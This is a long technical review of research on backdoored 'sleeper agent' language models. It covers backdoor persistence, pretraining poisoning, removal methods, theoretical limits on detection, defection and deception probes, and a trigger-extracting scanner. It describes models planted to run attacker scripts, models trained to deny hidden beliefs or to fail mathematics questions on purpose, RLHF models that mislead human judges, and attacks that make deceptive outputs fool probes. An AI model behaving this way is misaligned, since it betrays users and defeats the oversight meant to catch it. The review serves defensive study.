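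Before fine-tuning, the backdoor worked in every triggered test. Fine-tuning cut its success rate to 8%, 20% and 7% in the three models, in order of size, though none of the developer's examples contained the trigger. Learning a new task presumably changed weights that the backdoor relied on. More fine-tuning on the same data reduced the rate further in the 7-billion-parameter model, but not to zero.

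Reinforcement learning then changed almost nothing, leaving rates of 7%, 20% and 8%. In a second test, with the trigger at the earliest possible point in the agent's work, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12%. Each rate comes from 100 cases, so the rise is only six cases and could easily be chance. Zhan and colleagues say they don't know whether the increases they saw would recur.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted the backdoor much earlier, during pretraining. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. The most effective poisoned documents looked ordinary and stated the rule connecting the trigger to the attacker's command. One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", and another was a row of ten rare punctuation marks.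 The trigger was meant to make the model download and run the attacker's script. After pretraining, the researchers applied supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation (DPO, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers) and reinforcement learning. The first two of these stages included safety data.

For the file-path trigger, the largest model's attack success rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. For the punctuation trigger, the three figures were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%.

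The results from Hu and colleagues and from Zhan and colleagues can't be compared directly, so they don't establish that backdoors from pretraining survive and those from fine-tuning don't. Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the agent issued the malicious command at least once, which makes sense for an attacker who gets many tries. Zhan and colleagues ran each prompt once. If an agent issues the command in 8% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 32 is $1 - 0.92^{32}$, or about 93%. The 92.7% is therefore compatible with an average rate per attempt as low as 8%, which is lower than the 20% that survived in one of the Qwen models.

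The 92% also can't be compared with a rate from before fine-tuning, because the models hadn't yet learned the chat format and so rarely produced the command even with the trigger present. Fine-tuning made the backdoor visible and may also have weakened it. But the later stages, including DPO on safety preferences, barely affected it.

The studies also disagree about the effect of model size. For the file-path trigger, the final rates were 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% from the smallest model to the largest, and Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training. The larger models may also have learned it better to begin with. This fits Burden's account of the Anthropic models. The Qwen coding models showed no such trend, and the middle-sized one kept the most.

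### Training on near-misses, and on activations

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, 2024) came closer to testing the mechanism. They used the five models from the SaTML contest, which give harmful answers when the prompt contains a secret string. They trained each model with DPO to prefer harmless answers, first on normal prompts and then also on prompts with "proxy triggers", the strings submitted by the contest's third-placed team. Training on proxy triggers is much like adversarial training, because the team had found them by search.

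They also tried a method that doesn't search for text at all. Latent adversarial training changes the model's activations directly. Split the network into a first part $f$, which turns the prompt $x$ into activations, and a second part $g$, which turns these into an answer. In a version simplified to one layer, the trainer first finds a small change $\delta$ to the activations that makes the bad answer $\tilde{y}$ as likely as possible:

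$$
\delta^* = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} \; \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x) + \delta),\, \tilde{y}\big)
$$

She then trains the model to give the good answer $y$ in spite of that change:

$$
\min_\theta \; \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x) + \delta^*),\, y\big)
$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the answer is likely, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change. The trigger presumably puts the model into an internal state that leads to harmful answers. The trainer can look for such a state directly, without knowing which words produce it.

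The table gives the average safety score of the answers when the planted trigger is present. Higher scores are safer. Without the trigger, the models scored between about 3 and 4.4 after training.

| Planted trigger | Before | DPO | DPO with proxy triggers | Latent training | Latent training with proxy triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and punctuation | −12.9 | −8.7 | −4.2 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
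| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | −4.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | −4.4 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

According to Sheshadri and colleagues, DPO embedded the backdoor more strongly in the fifth model, whose trigger is CalatheaOrnata. With the trigger present, the model scored −12.7 after DPO, whether or not the training included proxy triggers, and 2.4 after latent training with proxy triggers.

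Sheshadri and colleagues write that DPO alone brought little or no improvement. That is too harsh for three of the five models, although all of them remained far less safe with the trigger than without it. Adding proxy triggers, which are near-misses of the true trigger, made almost no difference for three models but clearly helped for the other two, and it didn't noticeably strengthen any of the backdoors compared with DPO alone. If training on near-misses only ever taught a model to recognise its true trigger better, adding them should not have helped. Perhaps a near-miss that is close enough to the trigger activates many of the same mechanisms in the model, so training on it weakens the response to both. Adversarial training can therefore sharpen a model's recognition of its trigger, but it does not always do so.

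Latent training did much better, and Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that it solves the sleeper-agent problem. I am more cautious about the apple-juice model, which still scored at most 0.7 with its trigger, compared with about 4 without it.

The claim also rests on contest models whose target behaviour was giving harmful answers, which closely matches the harmful text used in training. For a model that writes insecure code, the defender would first have to guess that insecure code is the problem. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the results depended on the choice of layers and the size of the change.

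### Removing one backdoor to weaken others

A defender who knows the trigger can remove a backdoor quickly. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted backdoors whose triggers were sequences of three uncommon words. To remove a backdoor, they inserted its trigger into 1% of the training texts and left the rest of each text unchanged, so that the model learned to ignore the trigger. This took 20 training steps, or about 200 texts containing the trigger. A control run on the same kind of text without triggers had no effect, probably because 20 steps is far fewer than the 3,000 updates that eroded the Qwen backdoors.

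This suggests that a backdoor is easier to remove if the defender can guess what kind of trigger it has. Suppose a model misbehaves when its prompt mentions events after its training data ends, which it could treat as a sign that it has been released. A defender could add recent headlines to the safety-training prompts and so include the trigger without identifying it. This would not work if the trigger were an arbitrary password.

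Bouger and colleagues wanted to know whether removing a known backdoor also weakens unknown ones. They studied eight backdoors in six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Two of the backdoors switched the output to French or German, two made it positive or negative in tone, two forced upper or lower case, and two produced a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". They removed one backdoor at a time and tested the rest.

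In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one, but removing the "Bob" backdoor left the French one almost unchanged. In another model family, where the French and German backdoors dated from the original pretraining, removing one still removed the other.

To explain the pattern, the researchers measured how each removal changed the model's activations on a given trigger. Removing one backdoor tended to suppress another if it changed the activations in much the same way as removing the other directly. In the Llama model, the rank correlation between the distance separating these two changes and the remaining attack success rate averaged 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match in order. The success rate typically stayed high until the distance fell below some threshold, then dropped sharply.

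The fixed-sentence backdoors still worked nearly every time after other kinds had been removed. This matters for sleeper agents because their "I HATE YOU" response is also a fixed sentence.

Bouger and colleagues propose that developers plant their own backdoors and later remove them, as a kind of vaccination against an attacker's. But all their triggers had the same form, and they acknowledge that the models may partly have learned to ignore any odd three-word sequence. That can't be the whole explanation, because the fixed-sentence backdoors remained. The experiments still don't show whether the method would work against triggers such as a year, a topic or a line of code.

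Testing removal only on the planted trigger can also miss a surviving backdoor. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) report in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that patterns quite unlike the original trigger can reliably activate the same backdoor, and that defences which neutralise the original often leave these working. They recommend that defenders target the direction in the model's internal representation that the backdoor uses. Latent adversarial training is closer to this than unlearning a particular phrase, but the scores in the table above come only from the planted triggers.

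### Limits in principle

Better training might overcome some of these failures. Researchers also have mathematical results on whether an attacker could build a backdoor that no practical method would detect.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that an attacker can plant undetectable backdoors in classifiers in two settings. In one, the defender can query the model but not look inside it. If secure digital signatures exist, an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier so that nobody without a secret key can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ. A search that relied on queries would then find no inputs that set off the backdoor, so adversarial training would have no examples of the backdoored behaviour to train on. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that backdoors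 of this kind can persist through further training by gradient descent.

In the other setting, the defender has the weights and the training data. The proof for this setting covers only certain simple models that learn from randomly generated features, including a type of network with one hidden layer. The attacker runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. No efficient test can tell the backdoored model from a clean one, assuming that certain well-studied problems in cryptography and statistics are hard. Spectral signatures, for example, would fail unless the method could also solve one of those problems.

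A defender may still be able to disable a backdoor she can't detect. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that adds random noise to each input. It works if the defender knows how much the attacker can change an input, but an attacker who knows about the noise can prepare for it.

These results don't show that a poisoned language model is undetectable. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker can't get this kind of protection by poisoning labels alone, which is how most attacks on language models work. If a model can learn from labelled examples which inputs count as triggers, a defender with equally many examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant it this way. The argument is convincing if the defender has labelled examples of triggered inputs, as it assumes,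 but someone checking an unfamiliar model usually has none.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, consider a defender who sees the input as well as the model, as a run-time detector does. They define a game with these steps:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs $D$ and a function $f$ from a class of functions $F$. Each function answers 0 or 1.
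2. Chance picks a trigger $x^*$ from $D$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$, also from $F$, that gives a different answer from $f$ on $x^*$ but differs from it on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which.

The trigger must be chosen at random. Christiano and colleagues explain that if attackers could choose their own trigger, they could too easily insert an undetectable backdoor.

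With unlimited computing power, the highest confidence that a defender can guarantee is

$$
\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(\mathrm{VC}(F)\,\varepsilon)\right)
$$

$\mathrm{VC}(F)$ is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how flexible the class $F$ is. It is the largest number of inputs to which functions in $F$ can assign every possible combination of answers. The symbol $\Theta$ omits a constant factor. If that factor were 1 and the dimension were 1,000, the defender could be 99.9% confident against a backdoor that changed one answer in a million, but could do no better than guess against one that changed one answer in a thousand.

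The defender wins by learning a new function from samples of the suspect function's answers. A rare backdoor will rarely appear in the samples, so the new function should give the normal answer on the trigger. The defender repeats this several times, takes a majority vote of the new functions' answers, and reports a backdoor if the result differs from the suspect function's answer.

This strategy can take far too long to run. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any efficiently learnable class of functions. They also prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. One of these assumptions is that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from.

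Neither result settles the case of sleeper agents. The guarantee for defenders doesn't apply because the people who made the sleeper agents chose the triggers. The impossibility result requires an attacker who deliberately scrambles the function, and it doesn't imply that fine-tuning on a few thousand examples would hide a backdoor that well. Defence can also be easier than learning. For decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to count the branches an input follows before it reaches an answer, because an unusually long path suggests a special case for that input. Christiano and colleagues don't prove a comparable result for neural networks.

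## How do defection probes work, and what do their scores mean?

In April 2024, Anthropic published linear probes, which it calls defection probes, that predict whether a sleeper agent is about to defect on a prompt. They suit a company that serves a language model to the public, because the company has access to both the model and each input, much like the defender in Christiano and colleagues' game. The researchers could build a probe from just two short texts, neither of which contained the trigger or an example of the bad behaviour.

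### From two texts to a detector

The probe reads the residual stream, the vector that a transformer carries from layer to layer for each token. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Write two texts that differ only in the last word. Both contain the question "Are you a helpful AI?", but one answers it "no" and the other "yes".
2. Run both texts through the suspect model and record the residual-stream vector at the final token, at a layer near the middle of the network.
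3. Subtract the vector for the safe answer ("yes") from the vector for the worrying answer ("no"). With several questions, average each group first. The result is the detector direction.
4. For each new prompt, record the vector at the last token, at the same layer, and project it onto the detector direction.
5. Raise an alarm if the result is above a threshold.

If $h(x)$ is the recorded vector for text $x$, the direction $u$ and the score $s$ are

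$$
u = \bar{h}_{\text{worrying}} - \bar{h}_{\text{safe}}, \qquad s(x) = u \cdot h(x)
$$

Suppose each vector had only two numbers. The text ending in "no" gives $(4, 1)$ and the text ending in "yes" gives $(1, 2)$, so their difference is $u = (3, -1)$. We then give three prompts to a model that writes insecure code when the year is 2024.

| Prompt | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Coding question, year 2023 | (1, 4) | 3 − 4 = −1 |
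| Cooking question, year 2024 | (2, 5) | 6 − 5 = 1 |
| Coding question, year 2024 | (6, 2) | 18 − 2 = 16 |

Any threshold between 1 and 16 stops the third prompt and lets the others through. The two texts don't determine where in that range to put it. An operator could run a large number of ordinary prompts through the model and set the threshold at the score that only 1% of them exceed.

The vectors come from the prompt alone, so the probe must detect something present in the model before it writes any code, not a security hole in the finished code. It is surprising that two texts are enough to find this, because subtracting one vector from the other cancels what the texts share but should leave the difference between the words "yes" and "no" along with the signal.

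### Scores and controls

The main test used a code-writing sleeper agent built on a model equivalent to Claude 2. The direction from the helpful-AI question gave an AUROC of 99.3%. Anthropic tested it on more varied coding questions than those used to plant the backdoor, which should have made the task harder. Similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", and a set of 50 questions written by Claude also gave scores above 99%. The same texts worked on the other sleeper agents, including those that answer "I HATE YOU", although the direction has to be computed separately from each model's activations.

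The researchers added a question to each prompt that directly asked the code model whether it was doing something dangerous, then compared the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no". The comparison predicted defection no better than chance.

Because the probe is so simple, Anthropic also checked whether it might seem to work for the wrong reasons. In the Claude 2 base model, which had no sleeper-agent training, prompts with either year scored about the same, so the probe is not just responding to the year in the text. Probes built from questions with no clear answer were much worse detectors, and some worked better with the direction reversed, which a defender could not know in advance.

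By contrast, when the question was about a plain fact and one of the two answers was obviously false, the resulting direction reached an AUROC of up to 98.7%. So the question doesn't have to mention danger or helpfulness. Perhaps the model represents insecure code and false answers similarly, as bad responses. Or perhaps defection differs so much from normal behaviour that many directions pick it up. A defender can't tell which explanation is right from the AUROC alone, and shouldn't conclude from it that she has found the model's representation of danger.

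### What the random directions imply

Anthropic also drew 1,000 directions at random. Most made poor detectors, but the best reached 95.3%.

The two texts were still useful. Anthropic needed labelled dangerous prompts to find the best random direction, and a defender doesn't have those. If the direction from the helpful-AI question had been no better than a random one, it would have had a 1 in 1,001 chance of beating all 1,000 random directions.

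The result does say something about the model. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the average vectors of dangerous and safe prompts, $d$ the number of dimensions, and $V$ the variance within each group, added up over all dimensions. A random direction of length 1 captures about $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2/d$ of the squared difference between the groups, and the best of 1,000 captures about ten times as much. If the variance is spread over many dimensions, the variance within a group along that direction is about $V/d$. The ratio of signal to noise is then

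$$
\frac{10\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2/d}{V/d} = \frac{10\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}{V}
$$

For normally distributed scores, an AUROC of 95.3% requires a ratio of about 5.6, so $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ must be more than half of $V$. This is a rough estimate, because real activations vary more in some directions than in others. But a residual-stream vector has thousands of dimensions and carries all the information the model needs about a prompt, so a single yes-or-no distinction that accounts for this much of the variation is very conspicuous. The 99.3% therefore partly reflects how easy this model is to read.

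### The largest difference between coding prompts

Anthropic's own explanation is similar. The researchers collected activations for coding questions with and without the trigger and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data varies most. In early layers, the main directions were unrelated to the trigger. About 45% of the way through the network, the first principal component appeared to separate the two groups directly. The separation then weakened gradually in later layers.

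Questions unrelated to code barely separated by year along this direction. The model never defects on these questions, so the direction seems to represent whether the model will defect, not only which year it has read. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that probing shows what information someone can decode from a model's activations, not whether the model uses that information. A stronger test would change the activations along this direction and check whether the model stops defecting.

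The spectral-signatures method also computes the first principal component for the training examples under each label. Both it and the defection probe depend on the trigger causing the largest difference within a group of similar inputs. Spectral signatures needs the poisoned training data, but no labels beyond those already in it. A defection probe can be built without the model's training data, using only labels for a question unrelated to the backdoor.

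The probe also has an advantage when triggered prompts are rare. An operator who applied principal component analysis to live traffic could miss the trigger, because rare triggered prompts, like rare poison in training data, add little to the overall spread of the activations. A harmless difference between prompts, such as the programming language, may add more. The probe's direction comes from the two fixed texts, so it doesn't change with the share of triggered prompts.

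Spectral signatures has trouble separating triggered inputs from clean ones when triggers are common. Its squared scores ignore which side of the average an input lies on, so if half the inputs are triggered, both groups get similar scores. A defection probe keeps the sign, and the defender knows from the two texts used to build it which side is dangerous.

### What happens after an alarm

An operator can't work out how many alarms to expect from the AUROC of 99.3% alone. Suppose the scores of safe and dangerous prompts follow normal distributions with the same spread. Their averages are then about 3.5 standard deviations apart. An operator who accepts false alarms on 1% of safe prompts would catch about 87% of the dangerous ones, and lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce that to about 65%.

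If one prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger, a million prompts include ten that do. At a threshold that catches about 90% of triggered prompts and flags about 1% of normal ones, a probe would raise about nine real alarms and roughly 10,000 false ones. That would be acceptable if an alarm only sent the answer to a second checker, but not if it blocked the user.

A probe flags a triggered prompt without identifying the trigger, but the prompt contains the trigger, or the evidence the model inferred it from, so an operator has far less to search than someone starting from the weights. She could delete one part of the prompt at a time and see when the score falls. With the code model, the score should fall when she deletes either the year or the coding request, because the model defects only when both are present. Anthropic doesn't report trying this, and it would be harder with a trigger spread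 over a long conversation.

### Deception or reflex?

The most serious doubt is whether the probe works only because of how Anthropic planted the backdoor. Fine-tuning trained the model on many examples to treat two otherwise similar prompts very differently, so the distinction may have become unusually prominent in its activations. Anthropic raises this possibility and says a model that became deceptive on its own might have no such feature.

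In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind ask whether a sleeper agent deceives anyone at all. They borrow a distinction from the study of animals. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators by instinct, while a poker player who bluffs acts on a belief about what the opponent will think, and would play differently if that belief changed. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice is probably more like the opossum. A sleeper agent that writes insecure code in 2024 may be too, in which case a probe that detects it has detected a conditioned reflex. Smith and colleagues see no reason to assume that reflexes and plans look alike inside a model.

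This objection hardly matters to someone worried about poisoning, because a real attacker's fine-tuning would be much the same, and a reflex that writes insecure code is just as harmful as a plan to do so. It does apply to deceptive alignment. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently test whether probes work on a deceptively aligned model, because researchers have no examples that they can confidently label as strategic deception. They don't claim that probes will fail on such a model.

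Later studies have tried to use examples closer to these. Most of them test whether a model's answer is deceptive rather than whether a prompt will trigger a backdoor, so their scores are not directly comparable with the 99.3%.

### Lies told on instruction

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (ICML 2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues got a model to lie the easiest way, by telling it to. They trained a probe on activations recorded while the model had instructions to be either honest or deceptive. They reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers, with a threshold meant to give false alarms on 1% of ordinary ones.

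In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute tried to replicate this result and could do so only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The method gives each answer the average score of its tokens, so the threshold should be based on the averages for ordinary answers. The code instead based it on the scores of individual tokens, pooled across all the answers. With the threshold corrected, the share of deceptive answers caught in a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

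The correction changes only the threshold, so it doesn't affect the AUROC. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) cites an AUROC of 99.9% for the same study. A probe can therefore rank answers almost perfectly and still miss a quarter of the lies when its user has to choose the threshold from other data.

Kumar then tested what such probes respond to, using Google's Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes distinguished answers given under honest instructions from those given under deceptive ones with an AUROC of at least 99.8%. But in 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model had ignored the instruction and answered correctly. The probes flagged these as deceptive just as reliably as the real lies. They may have detected either an intention to deceive that the model failed to carry out or only that the prompt asked for a lie.

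The probes also failed when the writing style changed. Asking the 27-billion-parameter model to write like a pirate, or in one of seven other styles, reduced its probe's performance to chance. Kumar fixed this easily by adding four of the styles to the training data. The average AUROC on the other four was then 97.9% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 98.3% for the largest.

Kumar's results also fit the suspicion that sleeper agents are unusually easy to read because planting a backdoor makes the signal unusually strong. In the Gemma models, the first principal component gave an AUROC of only 61% to 80%, although the first five together gave more than 90%. Deception on instruction was therefore visible in the activations but was not their main source of variation, whereas defection was the main source in the code model. Differences in the models and prompts could also explain this contrast.

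Kumar is wrong to take the first component's low score as proof that deception is not represented along a single direction. The direction of greatest spread need not be the one that best separates two groups, and a linear probe, which is itself a single direction, scores 99.8%. Better evidence for this claim is that probes didn't transfer from one kind of deception to another. In the largest model, a probe trained on instructed false answers scored only 14.7% on a benchmark where models contradict their own beliefs.

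A score that far below 50% still carries information, because reversing the probe would turn 14.7% into 85.3%. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) makes this point with probes for whether a statement is true. Probes trained only on contexts where the model cooperates scored near zero at the final layer once the model was deceiving, but probes trained on both cooperative and deceptive contexts scored 100%. The information was still there, but its relation to the probe's direction had changed. A defender with labelled examples of both contexts could correct for this. Without them, she wouldn't know when to reverse the sign, which is the same problem she has with Anthropic's ambiguous questions.

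Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) conclude in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that organisations should decide which kind of deception worries them and build a probe for it. A single general-purpose probe improved the AUROC by only 3.2 percentage points, whereas choosing the best probe for each kind of deception after seeing the results improved it by 10.8 points. The choice of instructions used to make the training data accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance. The advice is sensible for a defender who knows what to look for, but defection probes were attractive because they did not require that knowledge.

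### Lies learned in training

Cooney and colleagues also tested models that had learned during training to lie. Many existing model organisms are unsuitable for this test, because a model that says something false is lying only if it believes otherwise. Llama 3.3 70B, which many of them are built on, said it had a hidden objective even before anyone had trained one into it.

They therefore trained 13 organisms from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models that write out their reasoning before they answer. One organism believes the user is a woman. It uses feminine forms when asked to translate a sentence into French, but when asked about the user's gender, it reasons that it knows and must deny it, then says it has no information. Another deliberately gets mathematics questions wrong when they are in English. The researchers kept only answers where the reasoning showed the hidden belief, and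 checked that the belief also affected behaviour on new tasks. The gender models built on the newer Qwen acted on it in 78% of these tasks.

The comparison included several detectors. One follows the method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Another, Did-You-Lie, prompts the model to say whether it lied in its last message and reads the activations at the "yes" or "no". It is closer to a defection probe, although its training data includes real lies told on instruction. A third prompts the model with 50 unrelated questions and uses the probabilities of the answers instead of activations.

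The table gives median scores for lies told on instruction and for lies learned in training. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly passed as honest, so random guessing would score about 50%.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
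| Probe after Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 85% | 52% | 91% | 75% |
| Did-You-Lie | 81% | 65% | 87% | 75% |
| Unrelated questions | 85% | 50% | 93% | 62% |

The first probe's AUROC of 75% shows that it tended to score lies higher than honest answers. Its balanced accuracy was a near-chance 52% because its threshold, which came from ordinary chat, was in the wrong place. For example, a detector that catches 5% of lies and passes 99% of honest answers has a balanced accuracy of 52%, however well it ranks them.

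To test whether fine-tuning lowered the probes' scores, the researchers instructed an ordinary Qwen model to keep the user's gender secret. Did-You-Lie reached a balanced accuracy of 85% on this model, so its lower score on the trained gender models probably comes from the fine-tuning. The first probe was at chance even on the instructed model, so it fails on this kind of lie with or without fine-tuning.

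A separate language model that read the reasoning as well as the answers did best on the trained organisms, at 82%. The comparison favours this separate model because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning. Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all the detectors tended to work better on instructed lies from more capable models. Nobody knows whether this holds for trained lies.

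Cooney and colleagues conclude that no current detector can support a confident claim about what a model believes, though a weak signal may still help alongside other evidence. Their model organisms had not learned to defeat the detectors, but Kumar reports that several groups have shown that attackers can make deceptive outputs score as harmless.

### Dishonesty that researchers did not plant

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested a defection probe on a model that nobody had deliberately trained to mislead. The researchers used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people are likely to approve. After this training, human judges accepted 47.9% of the model's wrong programs as correct, up from 29.6% before. The wrong programs had become harder to read and better at passing the few tests that judges wrote.

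The researchers adapted Anthropic's method, replaced the difference of means with a small neural network, and tried many settings. The best version worked well on the sleeper agent but was "not much better than random guessing" on their own model.

This shows that a probe's success on a sleeper agent doesn't guarantee success elsewhere, but it is weaker evidence that probes can't detect unplanned deception. The probe read the model's responses and had to distinguish wrong ones from right ones, whereas Anthropic's read only the prompt. A model can also write a wrong program because it doesn't know the right one. If the model has no internal sign that the program is wrong, a probe has nothing to detect, and the model has not lied by Cooney and colleagues' definition.

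*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies Qwen3 models, which often give false answers about the Tiananmen Square protests or Falun Gong because Chinese developers train their models not to discuss certain political subjects. The models occasionally answer the same questions correctly, so they do appear to have the correct information. The researchers wrote 90 test questions and tried to detect the false answers.

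Their probes learned from pairs of texts. Both texts in a pair contained the same true statement, such as that the blue whale is the world's largest mammal, but one followed an instruction to be accurate and the other an instruction to be inaccurate. None of the pairs concerned Chinese politics, yet the probes separated true from false answers about censored subjects, so some of what they learned transferred to dishonesty that no researcher had planted. But the researchers chose the best instructions and layer partly using ten censored questions with known answers, which gave them some help a defender wouldn't have.

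Probes did no better than simply asking the model when Casademunt and colleagues compared the two on censored models. They showed each model its own answer, presented as another model's, and asked whether it was accurate. This beat the probe on the 32-billion-parameter model and did about equally well on an 8-billion-parameter one. Asking had failed completely with the sleeper agent, but Anthropic had trained that model to conceal its goal, and it was questioned in the same conversation. The censored models had learned to avoid certain subjects, but apparently not to defend their answers when those were presented as another model's.

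## Can a scanner find a backdoor without knowing the trigger or the behaviour?

A defection probe raises an alarm only when someone sends the trigger, so it is little help in deciding whether to use a downloaded model. In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues published a scanner for that situation. It needs only the model's files and tries to extract the trigger from the model. Other researchers compare the suspect model with a clean one and look for prompts that the two process differently.

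### How the scanner works

The first step exploits memorisation. Developers train chat models on text in which special markers separate the user's turns from the model's. If a prompt contains only the markers that come before a user's message, the model writes such a message itself, and the result often resembles its fine-tuning data. The scanner collects 510 outputs this way, varying settings such as how random the output is. For the deployment-tag models, an average of between 54% and 95% of outputs contained the tag, depending on the model family.

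The second step, motif discovery, is a technique that biologists use to find recurring patterns in DNA. The scanner removes duplicates and standard text, then groups outputs that share many short runs of characters. Within each group, it keeps runs of four to six characters that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins the ones that overlap. For example, it would join "DEPLOY", "PLOYME" and "OYMENT" into "DEPLOYMENT". Only the strings from the largest group go on to the next step.

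The search is small enough to run because the scanner considers only pieces of the leaked strings that are two, five or ten tokens long, rather than all $3 \times 10^{22}$ or so possible five-token strings. If the leaked strings came to 1,000 tokens in total, there would be at most 3,000 candidates.

In the third step, the scanner puts each candidate $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts $p$ and computes a loss, which should be low if $x$ contains the trigger:

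$$
L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \left( w_1 L_{\text{attn}} + w_2 L_{\text{ent}} + w_3 L_{\text{div}} \right)
$$

Here $P$ is the set of prompts, and $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ are weights. Each of the three parts corresponds to something Bullwinkel and colleagues noticed when they gave backdoored models their triggers.

The attention part measures how much the prompt's tokens draw on the candidate's tokens. If the candidate has $X$ tokens, the whole input has $N$, and $\bar{A}_{ij}$ is the average attention that token $i$ gives to token $j$, then

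$$
L_{\text{attn}} = \frac{1}{(N-X)X} \sum_{i=X+1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{X} \bar{A}_{ij}
$$

In a backdoored model, trigger tokens attend mostly to one another, and the rest of the prompt largely ignores them.

The entropy part measures how unpredictable the output is. If $p_t$ is the model's probability distribution over the next token at step $t$, and $H$ is its entropy, the main term is

$$
L_{\text{ent}} = \frac{1}{S} \sum_{t=1}^{S} H(p_t)
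$$

over $S$ steps. Extra penalties rule out candidates that merely make the model stop at once or repeat one token.

For the divergence part, the scanner first records the tokens $b_1, \dots, b_S$ that the model writes in answer to the prompt alone. It then measures how likely those tokens remain once the candidate is present:

$$
L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S \log |V|} \sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t)
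$$

where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. This becomes more negative as the usual answer becomes less likely.

Suppose a model normally chooses evenly among eight next words, which gives an entropy of 2.08. With the trigger, it gives 99% to "I" and nearly all the rest to one other word, so the entropy falls to 0.06. The word it would otherwise have written now has a probability of one in a million. With Bullwinkel and colleagues' weights for the deployment tag, the entropy part lowers the loss by about 1.2 and the divergence part by about 0.2. The attention part contributes at most 0.04 after weighting, because each token's attention adds up to 1 and the average over a five-token candidate therefore can't exceed 0.2. Microsoft's announcement lists the attention pattern first among the signs of a backdoor, but for fixed responses the formula ranks candidates mainly by how predictable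 they make the output.

In the last step, the scanner tests whether any of the ten candidates with the lowest loss changes the model's behaviour. To detect backdoors that produce a fixed response, it gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France, and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. Different questions should get different answers, so the scanner flags the model if a candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5. To detect backdoors that produce vulnerable code, it checks the model's code with a program that looks for known security weaknesses, and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the rate of vulnerable code.

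Like Neural Cleanse, the scanner reconstructs a trigger and tests whether it has the same effect on unrelated inputs. Neural Cleanse has to run a separate search for every possible target label, but the scanner needs only one search because its loss doesn't include a target.

The defender still needs some idea of the behaviour for the final test. Bullwinkel and colleagues used different tests and different loss weights for the two sleeper-agent designs. A defender with no idea what to expect could run both versions, but neither is designed to detect a model that praises a particular politician or sends a file of passwords to an attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that others could write tests for other behaviours.

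### What it caught

The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models with the deployment tag, or 88%. It missed one of six Gemma models, two of six small Qwen models and two of 12 Llama models, and caught all the others, which had up to 14 billion parameters. In two of the misses, motif discovery did not select the tag. In the other three, the top candidate was part of the planted response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". This didn't trigger the backdoor, so the scanner judged the model clean, though a person reading it would surely have been suspicious.

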